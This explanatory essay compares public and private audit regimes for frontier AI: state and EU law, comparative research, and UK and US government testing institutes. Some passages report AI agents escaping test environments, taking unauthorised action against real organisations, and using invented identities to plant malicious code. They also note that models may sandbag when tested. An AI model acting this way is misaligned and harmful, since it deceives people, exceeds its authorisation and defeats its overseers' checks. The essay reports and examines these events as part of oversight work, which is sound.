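# Public auditors and oversight boards for AI as alternatives to a private audit market

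## What an AI audit is and who can carry it out

In an AI audit, an outsider examines an AI developer's model, security or practices and judges them against stated criteria. TheVW developers audited are mostly what lawmakers call frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies test their own systems before release and often invite outsiders to test them too, but the company usually decides who gets access and how much they see. Governments in Europe and the United States are now deciding whether to change this. They could rely on a private market of auditors, much like the accounting firms that check corporate books, or have a public body audit developers or oversee the auditors.

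Companies have good reasons to examine themselves first. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, noted in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability, that in-house teams have easier access to the relevant material and that their methods were more mature than outsiders' at the time. The agency still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. A company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would, and it often keeps its findings private.

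People tend to use "audit" and "evaluation" interchangeably, but the difference matters for deciding who should do what. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do and produces a measurement, such as a score of 70 percent on a set of virology questions. An audit also needs a criterion. That score becomes a pass or a fail only once somebody has specified how much virology knowledge is too much. Where no agreed standard exists, as NTIA observed, an auditor may weigh many factors instead of answering yes or no, and readers then need to know the audit's scope and method to interpret the verdict. The measurements can also be unreliable. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

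### Three things to audit, in three steps

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk settings, from aircraft to company accounts, and sorts AI audits by what the auditor examines.

In a governance audit, the auditor examines how an AI developer runs itself, mostly by reading documents. If the developer has promised that a named executive will approve every release, the auditor can check the latest model's file to see whether that executive approved it.

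A security audit checks whether someone could steal or tamper with the developer's technology, above all the model's weights. These are the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. For example, if the developer keeps a register of every machine that stores weights, the auditor looks for copies on machines that aren't listed.

A model audit examines the AI itself. For example, it might test whether the AI can walk a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, and whether its safeguards stop it from doing so.

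Each of these audits has three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Stein and colleagues illustrate these steps with a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. The auditor first chooses or builds a suitable benchmark, which for a weapons risk may require experts on the weapon as well as on AI. Engineers then format the questions, connect them to the model and record its answers. Finally, the auditor reads the scores, decides whether the model needs more tests or repairs, and writes the report.

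The same organisation doesn't have to carry out all three steps. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in every step. For devices that emit radio signals, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Whether to use public or private bodies is therefore a separate question for each step. For example, a government that writes the tests but lets companies judge the results has a quite different system from one that judges the results itself.

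### How far inside the auditor can see

With black-box access, an auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, as any customer can. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internals, including the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Grey-box access lies between the two. For example, an auditor might see the raw scores the model gives each possible next word, but not the weights.

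An auditor's level of access limits what they can conclude. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, for example, a black-box tester will struggle to tell whether it lacks the information or has only been trained to withhold it, in which case a cleverer prompt might extract it. An auditor who also has a version with the safeguards removed can ask that version. A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform, and its outputs alone may not reveal this.

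Deep access is risky because each outsider who can reach the weights could leak them. Stein and colleagues add that the findings can be dangerous, since a record of a capable model's weak points can also show people how to misuse it. Black-box testing through an ordinary customer interface needs far less sensitive information.

### Five ways to arrange an audit

An auditor whom the examined company picks and pays has a reason to please it, because the company decides whether to hire the auditor again. Drawing on research into auditing, Stein and colleagues list leniency in the hope of reappointment as typical of auditors in this position. The worry is greater in AI because only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an auditor who loses one client has few others to turn to, and because the people whom a missed danger would hurt have no say in the contract. Reputation gives some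 protection. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a campaign group's case for private AI auditors, notes that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on the books of Enron, the energy company. But Andersen fell only after the fraud had done its damage. People who want earlier protection tend to look to the state, which, unlike a customer, can choose the auditor in the company's place, bar bad auditors, force a company to open its files, or send in its own staff.

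A government ends up with one of five arrangements, depending on which of these powers it uses. The last column of the table covers discipline of the auditor, not the developer.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who examines | Who judges | Who disciplines a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own choice of auditor | The developer | The developer | A private auditor | The private auditor | No dedicated body; courts, and clients who go elsewhere |
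| Private auditors under an oversight board | The developer, from auditors on the board's register | The developer | A private auditor | The private auditor | The board |
| Auditors assigned by a public body | The public body | The public body, or developers through a levy | A private auditor | The private auditor, the public body, or both | The public body, by ending the appointment |
| Reviews commissioned by a regulator | The regulator, or the developer with the regulator's approval | The developer | A private expert | The expert reports; the regulator decides what follows | The regulator, by refusing the expert further work |
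| Direct public audit | Nobody; the public auditor uses its own staff | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The public auditor | The public auditor | The agency's managers, with the legislature and courts above them |

In finance, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Proposals such as the FRONTIER Act would create an overseer for AI auditors. British financial regulators order "skilled person reviews", in which an outside expert answers the regulator's questions and the examined firm pays.

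The arrangements address the auditor's conflict of interest in different ways. Under an oversight board, the company still chooses and pays its auditor, and the board relies on the threat of punishment to keep the auditor honest. Assignment removes the company's choice, so auditors can no longer win work by being lenient. In a commissioned review, the company still pays but no longer controls the questions. Under direct public audit, the examiners don't depend on the company for business, although some may hope to work there later. Testing by government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute fits none of the five arrangements because it depends on the developers' consent.

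### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main American and European laws on frontier AI currently requires developers to undergo regular outside audits. Illinois will require them from 2028. California and New York require disclosure instead, and the EU combines a voluntary code with powers for the regulator.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on companies that have annual revenues above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to a billion dollars of damage. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess that risk. With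 each new frontier model, the company must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. On this wording, a company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

California's SB 1047 would have subjected developers' risk assessments and safeguards to third-party auditing, according to the California State Assembly's summary, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. This year the state adopted AB 1405, which, according to the Transparency Coalition, sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from conducting AI audits. The law restricts who may audit but does not require developers to hire an auditor.

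New York copied California's approach to outside checks almost word for word. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to describe their use of third parties and disclose how far evaluators took part, but it does not require an audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). A bill from May, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would add a yearly outside check on whether developers follow their frameworks. Developers could choose any verifier with no financial ties to them until 2029, and only a state-accredited one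 after that.

Illinois went further, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state to mandate independent third-party audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

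From then on, the developer must hire an auditor every year. It may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the work to be done on its premises. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

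The developer chooses its own auditor, within some limits. The Act does not provide for a state body to license auditors or discipline poor ones. Its civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to the developer. The developer also writes some of the audit criteria, because the auditor checks compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks, which include following a framework that the developer wrote. A developer could therefore pass by making modest promises and keeping them. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complained that the statute requires an audit while describing a profession that does not exist.

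The EU provides for outside evaluation less directly. Its AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but it does not require an outside evaluator. Outside evaluation is instead covered by a code that companies may sign to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

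Under that chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to the company's own tests. Independent means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A company can skip the outside tests if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In every case, the company itself judges the evidence and makes that decision, so the code provides for outside evaluation more than outside audit.

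The Commission can also evaluate models itself, through its AI Office, under *Article 92* of the AI Act. It may do so when the developer's information does not settle whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These powers match direct public audit and assigned auditors, but the Commission does not have to use them on any particular model. The detailed rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). They allow full white-box access, including weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the Commission may require the developer to switch off logging that would track what the examiners do. Before appointing an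 expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to the appointment but cannot choose the expert.

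## The case for government auditing AI developers directly

Supporters of direct public audit want governments to have powers like the Commission's and use them routinely. Stein and colleagues, who set out the argument in detail, base it on what certain tests involve, not on civil servants being better engineers than private auditors. A test for weapons knowledge, for instance, concerns harm to people who have no contract with the developer. It has no settled method, takes a lot of skilled labour to do properly, and produces results that could help an attacker. Stein and colleagues argue that independence matters most in such tests, and that a public body should be more independent than a firm the developer picks and pays. Government staff can also hold security clearances, and a statute can require the developer to give them access.

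They also argue that whoever has access to a company's systems learns the most about auditing them, and that a private firm may keep that knowledge to itself, as oil companies did with their climate research. By their account, regulators in aviation, health care and several kinds of cybersecurity used continued access to write better standards, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. On this view, a government that hands AI auditing to the market at the start may never learn enough to supervise it.

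Mandatory testing has political support, although governments could require tests without running them. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

### Who audits nine risky industries

To work out who should run AI audits, Stein and colleagues looked at who carries out each of the three audit steps in older industries, under eight American regimes and one European. They then rated each industry's conditions. Four of the ratings make up what they call criticality: possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information an auditor sees.

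These are all hard to measure, so they used proxies. For harm, they took the likelihood and impact of a typical accident from Britain's National Risk Register. For uncertainty, they counted pages of international technical standards and compared the number of standards in draft with the number in force. For verification cost, they used how invasive the test is, from a desk check to trials in real use. For sensitivity, they used the strictest secrecy rules that apply to information about the product.

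The table runs from the most public regime to the most private.

| Regime | What the public body does | Harm to outsiders | Uncertainty | Verification cost | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | Takes part in all three steps | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Aircraft safety | Takes part in all three steps | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Medical software | Takes part in all three steps | High | Medium | High | Low |
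| Large online platforms (EU) | Takes part in all three steps | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Cybersecurity at defence contractors | Takes part in two steps | Medium | Low | Low | High |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Mainly sets standards | High | Low | Low | High |
| Radio devices | Mainly sets standards | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Company accounts | Mainly sets standards | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
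| Ratings of securities | Mainly sets standards | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Verification cost tracks public involvement fairly well. The four regimes with the most public involvement all rate medium or high on it, and none of the other five rates high. Uncertainty shows a similar pattern, and harm a looser one. Sensitivity tends to fall slightly as public involvement rises. It is low for medical software, where the regulator takes part in every step, and high for radio devices, where the regulator does little. (Stein and colleagues describe audits of radio devices as less sensitive in their main text, which contradicts their appendix.) Yet sensitivity is one of their main reasons for giving government the deepest AI tests. The risk of leaks may still be a good reason, but these nine industries don't support it.

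Market concentration also matters because it affects how many audits are needed. A public body can examine a few nuclear operators one by one, but it can't test every new device that emits radio waves. Stein and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. For AI, they assumed six developers, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each. That gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, well above the 1,000 they count as high.

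They derive a three-step procedure from these cases. First, the government asks whether an audit is critical. If it is, a public auditor or a private one appointed by the government should do it. A company should choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standard. Second, the government considers efficiency by asking how many audits there will be and who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do them. A large number of audits that expose nothing sensitive is a reason to use private firms. Third, the government matches each task with the kind of auditor whose strengths suit it.

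Stein and colleagues emphasise public auditing, but their procedure would leave many kinds of AI audit to the market. Public bodies would take a direct part in model tests that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access and involve sensitive information. Private auditors would do governance audits, most security audits and standard black-box tests such as benchmarks, under a public body that accredits them and penalises failures.

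### From a nuclear plant to a bioweapons test

They work through one case in full, cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The next table compares it with an AI test in which examiners with white-box access try to get a model to explain how to build an advanced biological weapon. The AI figures are Stein and colleagues' 2024 values for the whole industry, but the ratings for harm and sensitivity are specific to this test.

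| Condition | Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | White-box bioweapons test |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | High: the risk register calls a civil nuclear accident catastrophic | High, though the register had no entry for AI |
| Uncertainty | Medium: over 2,000 pages of standards, with relatively few in draft | High: 12 requests for new standards under discussion |
| Verification cost | Medium: inspections and simulations | Medium or high: manual attacks on the model |
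| Sensitivity | High: restricted information | High: may draw on classified data |
| Market concentration | High: index of 1,500 | High: index of 1,875 |
| Rarity of skills | Medium: an analyst earns $122,000 | High: a deep-learning engineer earns $150,000 to $182,000 |
| Public attention | High: 43 million Google News results | Medium: 6.5 million results |

A nuclear plant's high criticality calls for an independent auditor. There are few operators, so a public agency can keep up even if it grows slowly, and public attention helps it get funding. The actual audit regime for nuclear plants fits this reasoning. Public bodies and plant staff collect the evidence together, public bodies judge it, and everyone involved helps develop the audit.

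The procedure gives much the same result for the AI test, favoring a public body or experts it appoints. Every part of criticality rates medium or high, and with only a handful of developers, the number of tests should be manageable. The obvious weakness is skill, since government would need both machine-learning engineers and weapons specialists. Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer. Including the developer's people reduces independence somewhat, but they know the model best.

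In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues apply similar reasoning to who should write the test. They first identify who has the necessary expertise, clearances, money and model access, then choose among those candidates by speed and independence. For the white-box bioweapons test, they pick government AI institutes, partly because the state's weapons experts can help without putting classified information at risk.

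Thurnherr and colleagues give a different answer when the worry is that a model will help someone make a biological weapon using information that is already public. Researchers can examine this with a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a relevant task. Such a study needs biologists, but no secrets and little special access. Thurnherr and colleagues would have public bodies fund several outside groups to develop it, and perhaps also oblige AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. They reach the same conclusion about black-box tests of hacking ability. They also warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, since much of the work on biological risk measures ordinary laboratory skills such as troubleshooting. They add that if a government AI institute did everything, a budget cut could bring down the whole system.

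The case for a public auditor is strongest for a fairly small set of tests, though a mistake in one of them could do great harm.

### Does the pattern show what governments should do?

Stein and colleagues describe who audits other industries, and they say outright that they don't measure whether the audits work. They assume, following earlier work in institutional economics, that oversight works when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's conditions. So the use of public auditors in the most dangerous industries isn't enough to show that AI should have them too, because a regime could fit the pattern and still work badly.

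The inference has some merit. Stein and colleagues briefly compared the American regimes with their British and European counterparts and found no major differences, and it would be odd if so many governments paid for inspectorates that added nothing. But governments copy one another, and they tend to create agencies after frightening accidents, whether or not an agency is the best remedy.

Greater danger does not always lead to direct government auditing. The nuclear regulator examines plants directly, while the power grid regulator mainly sets standards. Yet Britain's risk register rates both a grid collapse and a civil nuclear accident as catastrophic, and it considers the grid collapse more likely, at 1 to 5 percent compared with under 0.2 percent. Publicity separates the two cases better than danger does. Stein and colleagues' news search returned 43 million results for nuclear cybersecurity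 and about 50,000 for the grid.

The scoring is also rough. With only nine cases, one different rating can change the overall pattern, and some ratings are inconsistent with the study's own rules. "Medium" should start at a concentration index of 500, but Stein and colleagues rate radio devices (557) as "low" and the power grid (211) as "medium". They concede that their categories are somewhat arbitrary.

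A bigger problem is that AI has no definite place on the scale. If low counts as 1 and high as 3, the average across all the conditions is 1.5 for securities ratings and 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. Advanced AI ranges from 1.7 to 2.86 because its risks and the future shape of its market are uncertain. The low end is similar to industries that rely mostly on private auditors, while the high end is above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who thinks the danger is slight can therefore follow the same three steps and favor a private audit market.

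I think the comparison shows that direct public audit is normal in some hazardous industries, so the idea is not outlandish.

 To show that it also works better, someone would have to compare public and private examiners doing the same job.

### An American bill for compulsory testing

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed putting the Department of Energy in charge of testing advanced AI. The department oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it is used to classified work. Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that AI's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported".

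The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover anyone who develops a system using more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in California's law. On request, developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights. The Department of Energy would run standardised and classified tests, including attacks by specialists as skilled as sophisticated criminals or foreign agents, and would give each developer a formal report. Anyone who refused to take part, or released a system without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day.

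The bill would grant these sweeping powers without requiring models to pass the evaluations. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, but one that handed over everything could still release its model after an alarming report. The department would mostly carry out evaluations, and Congress would decide later what to do about the results. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including standards and licensing requirements. The programme would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

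Some dangers on the bill's list are hard to test in a laboratory. Examiners can check whether a model deceives its operators or resists being shut down, but they would struggle to measure its effect on civil liberties or "healthy labor markets", which depends on what millions of people and companies do with it.

In June 2026, the latest action listed on the legislative tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938* page was still the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported that the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China.

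### Europe's power to examine models

According to the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it examines a model under Article 92. It may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. A formal demand for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt an investigation of a systemic risk.

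The detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in July let examiners ask for more than weights and source code. They can also request access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They can set minimum speeds, which should prevent a developer from granting access but making the tests extremely slow. The Commission can find outside experts through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

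Unlike the American bill, the EU system ties the examination to consequences. Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market on an initial finding of infringement, before it opens full proceedings. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could even recall models "in extreme cases" (KIberblick, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

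The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in an interview that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, and that some models had become so powerful that evaluating them was getting harder (summarised in InternetUA, *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту*, 2026). The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The publicly reported steps so far do not include an Article 92 evaluation.

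An early case may test how far the powers reach. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models a company never releases. The American bill is more explicit, defining a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run, although its ban on deployment covers only access outside the company.

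### Inspectors on site

An examiner who visits for one evaluation sees a model at one moment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes beyond single visits and has stationed its own inspectors at commercial nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Its rules have required operators to give them office space and the same access as regular employees, and have barred staff from warning colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors observe the control room, walk through the plant and follow up equipment failures as they occur. The commission also limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they watch.

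The EU's rules allow access nearly this deep, but only for a particular evaluation and for a limited time. Hungary has proposed something closer to the nuclear model, with EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

Last July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, running in a test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business press. An inspector based permanently at OpenAI might have heard much sooner.

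An AI inspector would have much less to go on than a nuclear inspector, who can check a plant against its licence and detailed technical limits. Martino Lena objects that developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible to the AI Office without telling developers how to make them.

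## What government AI institutes test and what they cannot require

Britain and the United States each run a government institute that tests advanced AI, often before the public can use it. These institutes are the closest existing equivalent to a public auditor. Their staff work for the state, and developers sometimes give them versions of a model that are never released to customers. But developers take part voluntarily, and neither institute can block a release.

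### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. It is a directorate of the science and technology department, not a regulator with its own statute. It describes its job as research into what advanced AI can do and how to reduce the risks.

Developers work with the AI Security Institute by agreement. *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of the institute's publications, describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The list also includes a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026.

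Access under these agreements can be much greater than a customer's. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, in September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations unavailable to the public, and internal security information. The researchers also had early safeguards and data from Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, and tried to get around these protections. Anthropic then used their findings when it changed its defences. This is at least grey-box access, although Ticong doesn't mention access to the weights.

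Much of the institute's published work is about hacking ability. The institute also tests chemical and biological knowledge, the strength of safeguards, AI persuasion, help with fraud, and whether models would sabotage safety research. In October 2026 it reported on whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from the published papers. If they can, restricting access to the original tools is less effective than it seems.

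The UK's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Full public reports on a single named model are much rarer. The institute also publishes methods, software and general trends. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that the institute's findings inform its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other governments.

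### CAISI in the United States

The American institute began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration dropped "safety" and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change follows President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI" ("Super Intelligence") (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). The older name is still common, including on the centre's own web page, which has a "CAISI Research Blog".

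CAISI is a research unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Congress has funded it but hasn't passed a law establishing it. Its work is set by the commerce secretary and the president's AI Action Plan, which gave it seventeen tasks, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*.

The American institute's mandate is narrower than the British institute's in some ways and broader in others. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and it leads the government's unclassified evaluations of them. It must also serve as industry's main contact in government and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Those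 duties would be hard to reconcile with an auditor's independence.

CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as other research, and allow work in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

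NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers "frequently" supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement doesn't name the models or give the results. The figure is hard to compare with the British one because it counts evaluations, and one model can go through several.

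CAISI's mandate also includes examining what Chinese models can do, how widely people adopt them, and whether they contain backdoors, which are hidden ways for someone to take control. This year it assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. It and UK AISI also tested Kimi K3 and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and inspect its internals. The institutes need no agreement to study such a model once it is released, and in that respect their access to some Chinese models is more secure than their access to American ones. But they can't test it before release without the developer's help, and nobody can recall it afterwards. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.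 A dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model may therefore appear in a freely downloadable one within about half a year.

### One test, from access to release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already been testing the model's hacking skills, in what it calls pre-deployment testing. AISI's report does not include the date its access began, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers had days or months.

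The AI Security Institute began by testing Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden flag. The testers gave the model five runs at each of the harder tasks and let it use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. It succeeded at expert-level tasks 73 percent of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025.

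These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many steps across several machines, so the institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over involves 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

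A second simulation, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but the institute warned that this was not very reassuring, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network and its ability to handle the industrial part was barely tested.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had a way in, but it couldn't say whether the model would get through good defences. In the tests, the institute had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulated companies had no staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute urged potential targets to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs.

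Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, about 50 companies according to The Decoder. In its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks, Anthropic attributes the decision against general release to a "large increase in capabilities" and doesn't credit the British test. The institute's results are consistent with that decision, but this doesn't show that they caused it. Anthropic also planned to use the card's findings when releasing later models and designing their safeguards.

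The test did provide a check on Anthropic's claims. Some people had dismissed the restriction as publicity, and *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) cites the institute's result as outside support for what the company said.

The finding was out of date within about a month. By then the institute had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An auditor who had certified the April version would have had to repeat the assessment in May.

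Tests like these can also do damage. On 28 July the institute set several models a hacking challenge with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Most of those actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ticong describes one agent that tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm.

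The institute itself disclosed the incident and has since changed its security. Anthropic paused some external hacking tests and tightened its containment and monitoring. Turning off a model's safeguards and letting it act freely makes a test informative but also hard to run safely. A public auditor would face this problem as much as a private one.

### Who decides whether a test takes place

In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give UK AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The restriction of Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations at the time doesn't explain the refusal because, as Ticong points out, the institute had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. Ruberry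 (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the refusal raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them, according to a Politico report that Kelly (2026) summarises in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official defended it by saying "they're American companies".

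The administration dropped the request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a sign that Washington was softening towards international work on AI safety. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last. It also quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

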